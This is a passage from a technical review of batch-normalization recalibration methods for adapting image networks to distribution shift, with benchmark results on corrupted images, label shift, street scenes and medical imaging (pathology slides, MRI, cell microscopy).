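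DUA needs less than 1 percent of the target images, which suits a car that drives into fog. Mirza and colleagues added dense artificial fog to the KITTI street scenes and tested a detector trained in clear weather. DUA raised the average precision for cars from 30.9 to 51.4 percent, about halfway to the 71.3 percent of a detector trained on labeled foggy images. When they switched back to clear images, precision started at 84.9 percent, below the original 90.7, and recovered to 89.3. In a second round of fog it rose only to 48.3 percent, compared with 52.7 in the first. Smaller updates late in the stream could explain this.

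Mirza and colleagues conclude from the 300 random orders that DUA works with any arrangement of the data. The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because random shuffling almost never produces the long runs of one class that a real camera might.

MixNorm (2021) also keeps running estimates. Khurana and colleagues describe it as combining an online estimate of the target statistics with augmented images, and Kang and colleagues list it among the methods with preset blending weights. Unlike AugBN, a method with a running estimate can use earlier images to reduce sampling error, but its prediction for each image depends on the images before it.

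### A memory of recent batches

A running average gradually mixes old and new conditions. MemBN stores the statistics of recent batches separately, so it can delete them all when conditions change. Each normalization layer keeps the means and variances of up to 128 batches and combines them with the formula that PreciseBN uses, which includes the spread between batches. Including that spread is necessary when each batch is a single image, because the variance would otherwise omit the differences between images.

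The layer sets the target weight by comparing distances. Let $D_s$ be the distance from the current batch's statistics to the stored ones, and $D_m$ the distance from the current batch to the memory's average. Each distance adds the differences in the means and in the variances over all channels. The weight is

$$w=1-\left(\frac{D_m}{D_m+D_s}\right)^{0.3}$$

If the current batch is equally far from the stored statistics and the memory, the stored statistics receive 81 percent of the weight. If the batch is nine times as far from the stored statistics as from the memory, they still receive 50 percent. The exponent of 0.3 keeps the blend close to the stored statistics unless the shift is large. MemBN computes its weights during use, whereas TTN, an earlier method, learns them in an extra training phase.

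A weakness of this rule is that the weight depends on how close the *current* batch is to the memory, even though the memory becomes more reliable as it fills up. Sampling error puts a very small batch far from both the memory and the source statistics. The two distances then become similar, and the weight moves toward the source even if the memory holds a good estimate of the target.

MemBN detects a change of conditions by measuring how far each new batch is from the memory's average. All layers clear their memories if this distance exceeds the usual distance of the stored batches by more than a threshold, which is 6.5 standard deviations for batches of 64 or 200 images. A gradual change, such as dusk, might never trigger a reset, but new batches would still replace the oldest ones in memory.

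Kang and colleagues tested MemBN on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C with batches of 1 to 200 images, using the same memory length and exponent throughout. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods across batch sizes, most clearly for small batches.

### Choosing the weight without target labels

The best weight varied from 0.06 to 0.33 on ImageNet-C alone, and an operator without target labels cannot measure which value works best. Schneider and colleagues tuned $N$ on the four corruptions that the benchmark sets aside. Tuning this way requires labeled source images and a program that corrupts them, but no target labels. For batches of eight, their tuned blend reached an mCE of 65.0, matching the best value in the table. But the tuning corruptions belong to the same families as the test corruptions, so the result may not carry over to a new hospital or camera.

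The formula $N=\sigma_t^2/d^2$ needs no labels either, but it requires the true difference $d$ between the means, and estimating this from a small batch gives a biased answer. With eight independent samples and no shift, the expected squared difference between the batch mean and the stored mean is $\sigma_t^2/8$. Substituting this for $d^2$ gives $N=8$, although the right choice is to keep the stored statistics. With enough data to measure the difference accurately, blending is no longer needed to reduce sampling error.

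Distance-based rules such as MemBN's also have trouble with label shift. In the dog example from the first section, the measured distance would grow, so the rule would move the statistics toward the target even though the stored ones were correct.

Khurana and colleagues use the network's predictions instead. They run the network on each image with eight different weights, keep the three predictions with the lowest entropy, and take a majority vote. For segmentation they do this separately for each pixel. This was 0.1 to 1.3 points better than a fixed weight on all three tasks (last row of the AugBN table). It is also useful when some images come from the source and others from the target, since no single weight suits both.

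The vote relies on confident predictions being correct more often, but on corrupted images the weight with the lowest entropy may produce the most confident mistake. The small gains suggest that this was not a serious problem on these benchmarks. The method also processes each image and its copies under eight weights, which takes more computation than a fixed blend.

Two 2026 methods from earlier sections also set their weights without target labels. Touko and colleagues base their weights on the amount of target data, much as a fixed $N$ does, so their method depends on the recordings so far being typical of the target. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* bases its weights on the estimated domain, so it depends on the new domain resembling one the network has already seen.

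## Which layers and channels to recalibrate (2020–2025)

Most of the blends in the previous section give target statistics the same weight in every normalization layer. Early layers respond mainly to edges and colors, which a corruption changes in every image, while late layers respond to whole objects, some of which may be more common in the target data. Recalibrating only some layers or channels could keep much of the gain on corrupted images and avoid much of the loss under label shift.

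### Correcting only the last layer

The two single-layer experiments by Nado and colleagues seem to conflict. Recalibrating only the last normalization layer of a ResNet-20 did worse than no recalibration, but a network whose only normalization layer came before the classifier kept most of the gain in calibration.

The skip connections in a ResNet may explain the difference. The classifier receives the last block's output plus the signal that skips the block. If the last normalization layer is inside that block, recalibrating it corrects only the block's output. In the network with one normalization layer, the whole signal passes through that layer.

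Suppose the classifier outputs "dog" whenever the sum of the bypass and the block's output is positive. On a clean image, the bypass contributes −1 and the block 1.5, so the sum is 0.5. A corruption that doubles both signals gives a sum of 1, and the answer is still "dog". Correcting only the block's output gives −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which changes the answer. Correcting the sum restores 0.5.

But the network with one normalization layer didn't recover all of the gain, and Nado and colleagues conclude that recalibrating the internal layers helps too.

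### Where the statistics move most

Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between source and target statistics at each layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over the ImageNet-C corruptions. The distance was largest in the early and late downsampling layers. These layers are on the shortcut connections between groups of blocks and match the signal to the next group's grid size and number of channels. They receive the combined output of all the blocks in the previous group, so errors from several blocks may add up there.

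The effect of a corruption doesn't simply fade with depth. But a large distance between a layer's source and target statistics doesn't mean that the layer is a good place to recalibrate. Label shift can also cause that distance, and an operator's data may have label shift even though ImageNet-C does not.

### Why late layers suffer under label shift

When only some classes of CIFAR-10-C were present, Burns and Steinhardt prevented most of the loss by leaving the last 16 of 37 normalization layers unchanged. To check that position mattered, they left the first 1, 4 or 16 layers unchanged instead, which did not help. The contrast was weaker on TinyImageNet-C.

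They explain this by what the layers detect. Early channels detect features such as edges and colors, which occur in pictures of every class, so their means depend little on which classes are present. A late channel may respond mostly to one class, in which case its mean depends heavily on how common that class is.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same pattern in a ResNet-26. They recalibrated the network up to a chosen layer and kept the stored statistics after it. On clean CIFAR-10 images from a few classes, accuracy fell slowly as they recalibrated more layers, then faster near the last layers. On noisy images with balanced classes, stopping between layers 8 and 15 of 30 gave much of the benefit of recalibrating every layer. On noisy images from a few classes, stopping there gave much higher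 accuracy than recalibrating every layer, and often higher accuracy than using only the stored statistics.

The class that fills the batch loses the most signal. With ten equally common classes, the dog channel from the first section has a stored mean of 0.3. In a batch of dogs, the target mean is 3, so subtracting it removes the dog signal. In a similar channel for cats, the target mean is 0 instead of 0.3, so a cat picture normalized with these statistics would keep its full signal. Vianna and colleagues found that after they recalibrated on one class, accuracy on that class collapsed, while accuracy on the others fell less or rose slightly.

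In each layer, they also selected the 10% of channels whose target statistics were furthest from the stored ones, once for a batch of one class and once for a batch of all classes. The two lists overlapped more in early layers than in later ones. Lists from two single-class batches, such as airplanes and cats, could differ at any depth. Choosing what to recalibrate by layer alone ignores these differences between channels.

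### TTN: a learned weight for each channel

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, choose a separate target weight $w$ for every channel. The method has a short training phase after the network's ordinary training and before deployment. It uses labeled source images and altered copies of them, and it changes only the target weights. (Vianna and colleagues also use the name TTN, but for plain prediction-time batch normalization.)

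The first step estimates how sensitive each channel is to a shift. Lim and colleagues take 1,024 source images and make a copy of each with changed, inverted or removed colors. For image $i$, they compute the gradient $g_i$ of the classification loss with respect to the channel's scale $\gamma$, which measures how a small change in $\gamma$ would change the loss. They compute $g_i'$ in the same way for the altered copy. The similarity over $M$ images is

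$$s_\gamma=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{g_i\,g_i'}{|g_i|\,|g_i'|}$$

For a single channel each gradient is one number, so each term is +1 if the two gradients have the same sign and −1 if they differ. The offset $\beta$ gives a second similarity, $s_\beta$. After rescaling all similarities in the network to lie between 0 and 1, the method sets

$$d=1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_\gamma+s_\beta), \qquad w_0=d^2$$

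A channel with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an initial weight of 0.25, and one with 0.9 for both gets 0.01. The idea is that a channel needs new statistics if an alteration changes the gradients. But the gradients also depend on the layers after the channel, so a low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the channel's own mean and variance have changed.

In the second step, the network classifies altered source images in batches of 200, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimize

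$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{channels}}(w-w_0)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term keeps the weights near their initial values. During training and prediction, each channel blends its stored and target statistics with its own $w$, using AutoDIAL's formula for the variance of a mixture. The weights stay the same after deployment, so prediction takes no more computation than prediction-time batch normalization.

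The learned weights were larger in early layers and smaller in late ones. AutoDIAL's weights had a similar pattern, but only in the middle and upper layers. Lim and colleagues suggest that less of the shift remains in deeper layers, but this fits poorly with the large distances that Schneider and colleagues measured there. The weights may also be smaller in late layers because new statistics there disturb information about the classes.

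### How much the separate weights add

Lim and colleagues tested TTN on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with a WideResNet from the AugMix paper. The table shows error rates in percent, and the average covers batches of 200, 64, 16, 4, 2 and 1:

| Statistics | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Target only | 14.5 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 33.1 |
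| Schneider and colleagues' blend | 12.2 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 14.0 |
| $w=0.2$ in every channel | 12.5 | 12.9 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| TTN | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

TTN is best with batches of four or more, but a single weight of 0.2 does equally well across all batch sizes. This comparison favors the single weight, because 0.2 was the best of eleven values on the test images, while TTN learned its weights from source data. With α-BN's preset weight of 0.1, the average error was 14.4 percent.

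TTN is weak on single images because it learns its weights on batches of 200 and doesn't lower them when the target statistics become less reliable. On CIFAR-100-C, its error on single images was 57.7 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for the stored statistics. Its average error on that dataset was 42.3 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the simple blend. Multiplying all the weights by 0.4 lowered the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C to 15.2 percent but raised the error for batches of 200 to 13.2 percent.

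Lim and colleagues also compared a weight for each channel with coarser choices:

| Target weights | Error, 200 images (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| One per layer, learned | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| One for the network (0.40, the mean of TTN's weights) | 12.1 | 15.9 |

Learning a separate weight for each layer helped only with smaller batches; with large batches, one weight for the whole network was better. Much of TTN's advantage must therefore come from differences between channels in the same layer rather than from the trend with depth.

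The sensitivity estimate also matters less than the training. The initial weights gave an average error of 15.6 percent without further training. Starting from random weights and training with both parts of the loss gave 13.9 percent, the same as the full method. Training in that version still kept the weights near the estimate, which mainly helped with small batches.

On ImageNet-C with batches of 64, a ResNet-50's error was 93.3 percent with stored statistics, 74.2 percent with target statistics and 72.2 percent with TTN. The 93.3 percent figure is surprisingly high. Maharana and colleagues list 82.0 percent for stored statistics on the same benchmark and severity, so the test setup may have differed. TTN's two-point advantage over target statistics is a safer estimate of what it adds than its 21-point gain over stored statistics.

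The results on street scenes are more encouraging, because they include natural shifts. Lim and colleagues trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes and tested it on two other collections of real street scenes, BDD-100K and Mapillary, and on two computer-generated ones. With batches of two images, the mean intersection over union, in percent, was:

| Target | Stored | Target only | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
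| BDD-100K | 43.5 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| Mapillary | 54.4 | 47.6 | 56.9 |
| GTAV (synthetic) | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| SYNTHIA (synthetic) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Cityscapes (no shift) | 76.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 |

Fully replacing the source statistics lowered the score on both real targets, while TTN raised it by 3.9 points on BDD-100K and 2.5 on Mapillary. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that blends source and target statistics with one fixed weight for all channels, so some of TTN's gain may come from blending alone rather than from selecting channels.

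TTN reduces the damage from label shift but doesn't eliminate it. When Lim and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10-C images by class, so that most batches of 200 contained only one class, the error was 77.6 percent with target statistics, 35.8 percent with TTN and 18.3 percent with the stored statistics. TTN's procedure alters the training images to imitate a change in appearance, but not a change in class frequencies.

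### Channel-selective normalization: protecting class information

Vianna and colleagues' channel-selective normalization keeps the stored statistics for channels that respond to particular classes, whereas TTN uses more of the target statistics for channels that respond to a change in appearance. A channel could respond to both, and the two methods would then treat it differently.

Before deployment, the method passes labeled source images of each class $c$ through the network and records every channel's mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. It then computes the squared Wasserstein distance to the stored statistics and averages it over the classes:

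$$W_c^2=(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2, \qquad S=\sum_c p_c\,W_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the assumed share of class $c$ in the target batch. In layer $k$ of $K$, the channels with the highest scores $S$ keep their stored statistics, and the others use those of the batch. The share that keeps them rises in a straight line from 0 percent in the first layer to 100 percent in the last. Each channel thus has a target weight of either 0 or 1.

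The method runs twice on each batch. The first run assumes that all classes are equally common. Its predictions provide an estimate of how common each class actually is, and the second run uses that estimate to recompute the scores.

In the dog example, the squared difference in means is 7.29 for dogs and 0.09 for each of the other nine classes. Ignoring the standard deviations, the channel's score is 0.81 if the classes are equally common, 6.57 if nine tenths of the batch are dogs, and 0.09 if the batch has no dogs. The second run therefore protects the dog channel when the batch is mostly dogs and can recalibrate it when the batch has none.

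Vianna and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 500. They report changes relative to the stored statistics, which the table converts to accuracy in percent:

| Images | Classes in the batch | Stored | All channels recalibrated | Selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 95.0 | 19.9 | 87.0 |
| Clean | 3 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 91.9 |
| Clean | 10 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Highest severity | 1 | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
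| Highest severity | 3 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 72.3 |
| Highest severity | 10 | 53.1 | 78.3 | 76.2 |

On badly corrupted images, selection is 2.1 points worse than recalibrating every channel when the classes are balanced and 46 points better when the batch has only one class. If a deployment had only these two kinds of batch, recalibrating every channel would be better on average only if more than about 96 percent of the batches were balanced. On clean images, the stored statistics are best for every mix of classes. They are also 2 to 9 points better than selection on single-class batches at the four lower severities.

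An ablation on single-class batches at the highest severity separates the parts of the method:

| Version | Change from stored statistics (points) |
|---|---|
| All channels recalibrated | −42.2 |
| Depth rule, random channels within each layer | −14.1 |
| Depth rule and scores, equal class shares | −1.3 |
| Full method, estimated class shares | +3.8 |
| True class shares | +8.1 |

The depth rule alone, which needs no source data, provides about 60 percent of the improvement over full recalibration. The scores add another 13 points, and the second run adds 5. The ablation doesn't include a fixed cutoff, such as leaving the last half of the layers unchanged, so it is unclear whether the gradual rule is better than a fixed one. A batch takes 0.89 seconds with the second run, compared with 0.49 for one run and 0.39 for ordinary recalibration.

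Selection also helped on liver ultrasound images from another hospital. But when all the target patients had fatty liver, selection beat the stored statistics only after Vianna and colleagues added severe noise to the images.

### Late layers in vision transformers

In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did better on ImageNet when only the half of the network nearest the output was corrected than when the whole network was. Their method matches the percentiles of each channel to those of the source, which corrects the whole shape of the channel's distribution instead of just its mean and variance.

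They propose that the bypass is again the reason. These transformers normalize at the start of each block, after the bypass has branched off, so a correction there leaves the bypassing signal unchanged. That uncorrected signal passes to later blocks, which makes corrections in early blocks less effective. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiment tested corrupted images rather than label shift, but it suggests that the preference for early layers may not carry over from convolutional networks with batch normalization to other designs.

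### Choosing from source data alone

An operator with labeled source images can measure the possible loss and gain in accuracy from recalibration before deployment. Recalibrating on clean held-out images of a single class shows how much accuracy label shift can remove, because the images have no other shift to correct. Recalibrating on altered copies with balanced classes shows how much accuracy there is to gain. Repeating both tests with different layer cutoffs would show where recalibrating further layers starts to lose more accuracy than it gains.

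The exact alteration may not matter much. Lim and colleagues replaced their usual alterations with each of the 15 test corruptions in turn, and TTN's average error on CIFAR-10-C barely changed. But all of these are synthetic changes to the whole image, so this doesn't show that the weights would suit a shift in viewpoint or background. The operator also can't tell from source data how unbalanced the target batches will be, and has to estimate this from the application. A camera that films one object for minutes needs an earlier cutoff than a service that mixes photographs from thousands of users.

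Someone who downloads a trained network without its training data can't compute TTN's weights or the class scores, but can still choose the layer at which to stop recalibrating. If label shift is likely, the two CIFAR-10 experiments on layer choice suggest recalibrating roughly the first quarter to the first half of the normalization layers, or slightly more.

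## Scanner, site and laboratory shift in medical and biological images (2017–2026)

Images from hospitals and laboratories meet some of the conditions under which recalibration works best, because a scanner or a batch of tissue stain affects all the images made with it in a similar way, as a synthetic corruption does in ImageNet-C. But hospitals also treat different patients. If one sees more cancer than another, the target statistics reflect this too, and recalibration can remove a real difference in disease along with the effect of the scanner.

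### Equipment and patients change together

*Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides the differences between medical datasets into four kinds: the type of imaging, the scanning protocol, the patient population and changes over time. Protocol differences most resemble a synthetic corruption. If new scanner settings multiply every pixel value by one constant and add another, recalibration can reverse the change almost completely, as in the algebra for lower contrast.

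Real equipment often affects some tissues more than others. A stronger dose of a stain that colors cell nuclei darkens a tumor packed with nuclei more than the fat beside it. Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call this a conditional shift, because the images within each class change differently. A single correction per channel can only approximately undo such a shift.

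Differences between patients can also hide the effect of a scanner. Suppose a channel averages 3 on image patches with tumor and 0 on healthy ones, and half of the source patches contain tumor. The stored mean is 1.5. A new scanner adds 1 to every activation, but only a tenth of the target patches contain tumor, so the target mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the variance stays out of the calculation, an average healthy patch becomes:

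| Scanner | Mean subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.5 (stored) | −1.5 |
| New | 1.5 (stored) | −0.5 |
| New | 1.3 (target) | −0.3 |
| New | 2.5 (target, if half the patches had tumor) | −1.5 |

The scanner and the patients have both changed a lot, but the stored and target means are nearly equal, so measuring the distance between them would not reveal the change. Recalibration moves healthy patches slightly further from the correct value.

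### RxRx1: the same experiment in 51 runs

Laboratories that test many treatments repeat their experiments over months, and small technical differences between repetitions affect the images. Biologists call this a batch effect, where a batch is one run of the experiment. *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset for studying this effect, with 125,510 microscope images of human cells from 51 runs at least a week apart. Every run used one of four cell types and the same 1,108 treatments, each designed to suppress a different gene. The network has to identify the treatment from the image.

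Sypetkowski and colleagues trained on 33 runs and tested on the other 18. They also trained and tested on images from all 51 runs, which shows how accurate the network can be when the test images come from runs used in training.

Their version of AdaBN normalizes each run with its own statistics during both training and prediction, so every training batch contains images from only one run. This satisfies the consistency requirement from the RetinaNet experiment, but the result therefore doesn't show what recalibration would do for a network trained on mixed batches.

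They compared AdaBN with gradient reversal, which trains the network's features until a second classifier can no longer tell the runs apart. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of such a classifier, for which chance is about 2 percent:

| Method | Accuracy, new runs (%) | Accuracy, familiar runs (%) | Accuracy at identifying the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1 | 91.1 | 59.2 |
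| Gradient reversal | 71.2 | 89.1 | 1.8 |
| AdaBN | 87.1 | 91.1 | 16.4 |
| AdaBN and gradient reversal | 86.2 | 90.2 | 2.3 |

AdaBN closed three quarters of the 16-point accuracy gap between new and familiar runs. Gradient reversal removed almost all information about the run from the features but lowered accuracy on new runs. It trains the model to ignore differences among the training runs, but a new run may differ in other ways. AdaBN instead computes a new correction for each run.

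The gain was similar, at 8 to 13 points, for four network architectures and three kinds of data augmentation. It was much larger for the bone-cancer cell line U2OS, which appeared in only three of the training runs. Accuracy on these cells rose from 26.1 to 68.2 percent.

Sypetkowski and colleagues standardized each color channel of an image with that image's own mean and standard deviation before passing it to the network. When they used the whole dataset's statistics instead, accuracy was 60.8 percent with ordinary training and 78.4 percent with AdaBN. This per-image standardization therefore removes a large part of the batch effect, but AdaBN still raises accuracy by a further 12 points.

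RxRx1 suits this method unusually well. Each run supplies about 2,460 images and repeats the same treatments, so there is no label shift between runs. The runs do differ in cell type, and normalizing with each run's own statistics removes this biological difference along with the technical ones. This is harmless when the task is to identify the treatment. Sypetkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task treats every difference unrelated to the treatment as a batch effect, even if it is biological. In a hospital, however, a biological difference between two groups of patients may be what the doctor wants to detect.

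### Stained tissue and the mix of tissue in a slide

Pathologists cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and examine them under a microscope or as digital scans. Each step can change the colors, and institutions follow different protocols, so many analysis programs normalize the colors first. Reinhard's method, one of the oldest, matches the mean and standard deviation of each color channel to those of a reference image. Recalibration applies the same calculation to a network's internal channels.

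Stain normalization has the same weakness. *Classification of breast cancer histology images using transfer learning* (2018), which uses Reinhard's method, notes that matching color statistics assumes the two images contain similar proportions of each stained tissue component. If the reference is mostly fat and the new slide is mostly tumor, the method lightens the tumor's nuclei until the averages match.

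Bug, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Context-based Normalization of Histological Stains using Deep Convolutional Features*, tried to avoid this by making the correction depend on the surrounding tissue. Their layer extends batch normalization:

$$y = \gamma(z)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta(z)$$

Here $z$ describes the tissue around a pixel, and a network pretrained on ImageNet computes it. Ordinary batch normalization uses the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ everywhere in a channel, but this layer can use different values for a nucleus and the material around it. To train the layer without matching pairs of images, Bug and colleagues distorted the colors of slides from one protocol and had the network restore the originals.

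To test the method, they cut each of five blocks of lung-cancer tissue into nine consecutive slices. One slice from each block had the standard preparation, two were twice or half as thick, and six had twice or half the concentration of one or both stains. Neighboring slices contain almost the same tissue, so most of the color differences come from the preparation. On 225 images from these slices, the method matched the reference colors more closely than four earlier methods did. It sometimes left faint tile patterns in the images.

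Bug and colleagues point out that the shared tissue helped Reinhard's method and another older one, so the scores of these two methods are an upper limit on what to expect from them elsewhere. The study measured color and image structure, and it shows that recognizing the tissue can make color correction more reliable. It did not test whether a classifier would then find more tumors.

### Camelyon17 and hospitals that keep their own statistics

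Camelyon17 contains lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses the version from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for natural shifts. This version has 455,954 small patches, each labeled by whether its center contains tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, and the other two supply 34,904 and 85,054 patches for testing on new hospitals.

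All these patches come from only 50 slides, an average of ten per hospital. Staining also varies between slides from the same hospital, so the statistical correction in that paper includes a separate term for each slide. A network recalibrated on one slide could therefore work poorly on the next.

Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020), in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, used Camelyon17 and the two-hospital Camelyon16 to test SiloBN, a method for hospitals that train one network without pooling their images. Each hospital keeps its own normalization statistics and never shares them, which reduces how much patient information might leak. A central server averages all the learned weights, including the affine parameters, whereas FedBN keeps the affine parameters local too.

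The table gives the area under the curve, or AUC, averaged over hospitals. In FedAvg, the standard method, the server averages the statistics along with the weights. The federated methods exchanged weights after every ten training steps:

| Training method | Camelyon16 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled images | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Each hospital alone | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| FedAvg | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SiloBN | 0.94 | 0.88 |
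| FedAvg, network without batch normalization | 0.92 | 0.89 |

SiloBN matched training on pooled images, while sharing the statistics hurt performance, probably because the averaged statistics fitted none of the hospitals well. But a network without batch normalization did about as well as SiloBN. Andreux and colleagues note that their network is shallower than usual and works better without batch-normalization layers, so a deeper network might give a different result. The Camelyon17 results also vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.22.

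SiloBN shares the affine parameters between hospitals but not the batch-normalization statistics, so a hospital that joins after training lacks only the statistics. Andreux and colleagues propose computing them with AdaBN on the new hospital's images, which requires no labels.

To test this, they trained on the Camelyon16 hospitals and classified images from the five Camelyon17 hospitals. FedAvg without batch normalization reached an average AUC of 0.92, ranging from 0.86 to 0.98 across hospitals. SiloBN with AdaBN had a higher average AUC and varied less. The experiment did not test SiloBN with a training hospital's statistics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recalibration.

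These results also provide little evidence about differences in disease frequency. Andreux and colleagues limited class imbalance by taking at most 1,000 patches from each healthy Camelyon16 slide and 100 from each healthy Camelyon17 slide, so the share of tumor in their data doesn't match what a hospital would see.

### New normalization layers for each MRI scanner

A small change in the settings of one magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner can alter the brightness of tissues in its images. In *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols*, Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues (2018) trained a network to outline seven brain structures in scans from three sources. The sources shared the convolutional filters, but each had its own normalization layers.

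The method needs about four labeled scans from a new scanner. It tries the existing sets of normalization layers and copies the set that works best. It then tunes the copy on two of the labeled scans and uses the other two to decide when to stop, leaving the filters unchanged.

Karani and colleagues tested this on two new datasets, ABIDE and IXI. The scores are Dice coefficients, which equal twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect score is 1.

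| Adaptation | ABIDE | IXI |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing normalization layers | 0.461 | 0.288 |
| New normalization layers, 4 labeled scans | 0.841 | 0.715 |
| Whole network with shared layers, 4 labeled scans | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| New network, 20 labeled scans | 0.893 | 0.810 |

The new normalization layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tuning the whole network gave slightly better results on the new scans but worse results on the old ones. After tuning on IXI, the fully tuned network's Dice score on one of the original datasets fell from 0.853 to 0.075. With separate layers, performance on the old scanners stays the same, because the network keeps the old scanners' normalization layers and the shared filters don't change.

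The score depended heavily on the choice of layers. ABIDE and IXI use two kinds of MRI, T1-weighted and T2-weighted, and the same tissue can look bright in one and dark in the other. With layers trained on T2-weighted scans, the score on ABIDE's T1-weighted scans was only 0.032.

This experiment is often relevant to recalibration but doesn't test it, because Karani and colleagues tuned the affine parameters with labels and did not report results from recomputing the statistics alone. Their reference outlines came from FreeSurfer, an automatic program, so the scores measure agreement with FreeSurfer rather than with experts.

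The datasets differ in patients as well as scanners. One of the original sources is an Alzheimer's study, and ABIDE is a collection of scans for autism research. Separate layers correct for both kinds of difference, and the scores can't show how much each contributes.

### MS-Net: prostate scans from three sites

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2020), in *MS-Net*, studied the outline of the prostate in 79 MRI scans from three hospitals. Sites A and B supplied 30 scans each and site C supplied 19. The sites differed in scanner maker, magnetic field strength, or the receiving coil placed on or in the patient. A network trained at one site did poorly at the others, as these Dice scores in percent show:

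| Training site | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5 | 76.4 | 56.8 |
| B | 70.1 | 90.5 | 50.3 |
| C | 57.9 | 55.3 | 90.7 |

Training on all three sites together gave an average of 87.1 percent. Standardizing the brightness of each scan raised this to 90.3, slightly below the 90.6 of three separate networks. Also giving each site its own normalization layers raised it to 90.9. The full MS-Net also trains an extra branch for each site and uses its predictions to guide the shared network, which raised the score to 91.7.

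Standardizing the scans raised scores by about 3 points, and the separate layers raised them by less than one. The second gain is uncertain because the test set contained only about 16 scans and scores varied by 2 to 3 points between patients. Liu, Dou and colleagues report statistical tests for the full method but not for the separate layers alone.

Site C also shows why equipment and disease are hard to separate. Its scans used no special coil, and 17 of its 19 patients had prostate cancer, while most patients at the other sites did not. If its activations differ from those at the other sites, we can't tell from their means and variances how much of the difference comes from scanning without the coil and how much from the cancer.

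MS-Net needs labeled scans from every site. It also needs the site each scan came from, which the file's header usually contains. For a site without its own layers, Liu, Dou and colleagues ran each scan through the layers of all three training sites and averaged the results. On 20 scans from another collection, this gave a Dice score of 70.7 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for the network trained on all sites with shared layers.

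The difference is small for a sample of 20 scans, but it suggests that separate layers can hurt performance at a new site. Computing new statistics on the 20 scans would have been a natural next test, though not a complete solution, because MS-Net's affine parameters are also specific to each site.

### OSUDA: adapting without the source images

Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from sharing its training images, so source-free methods use only the trained network and unlabeled target images. *Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2021) introduced OSUDA, a source-free method for outlining brain tumors in MRI scans.

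OSUDA starts with the stored statistics and moves toward those of the target batches. At adaptation step $k$, the target weight and the mean are

$$w_k=1-\eta_0e^{-k}, \qquad \mu_k=w_k\,\mu_{\text{batch}}+(1-w_k)\,\mu_s$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The constant $\eta_0$ is at most 1. If it equals 1, the stored statistics have 37 percent of the weight after one step, 5 percent after three and less than 1 percent after five. The transition is therefore quick, and the layer soon depends almost entirely on the current batch.

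OSUDA also trains the network on two losses. The first is a consistency loss, which keeps the affine parameters close to their source values $\gamma_s$ and $\beta_s$:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\sum_{\text{channels}}(1+\alpha)\big(|\gamma-\gamma_s|+|\beta-\beta_s|\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is larger for channels whose ratio of mean to standard deviation has changed little, as in TransNorm. The second loss is the entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the predictions are more confident. Its weight falls to zero during training, since a network can also reduce entropy by assigning every pixel to the same class.

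Liu, Xing and colleagues used BraTS 2018, a dataset of 285 patients with brain tumors. In one test, they trained on fast-growing, high-grade tumors and adapted the network to low-grade ones. In the other, they trained on T2-weighted scans and adapted to three other kinds of MRI. The Dice scores, in percent, were:

| Method | High grade → low grade | T2 → other MRI types |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 58.4 | 22.6 |
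| OSUDA without the entropy loss | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| Full OSUDA | 61.9 | 57.8 |
| Best method with access to source images | 62.2 | 66.1 |

The second row appears to measure little besides recalibration. Without the entropy loss, only the consistency loss remains, and it starts at zero because the affine parameters still have their source values, so gradient descent changes nothing. If the published formulas describe the whole procedure, new statistics account for about two thirds of OSUDA's gain in the first test and 97 percent in the second.

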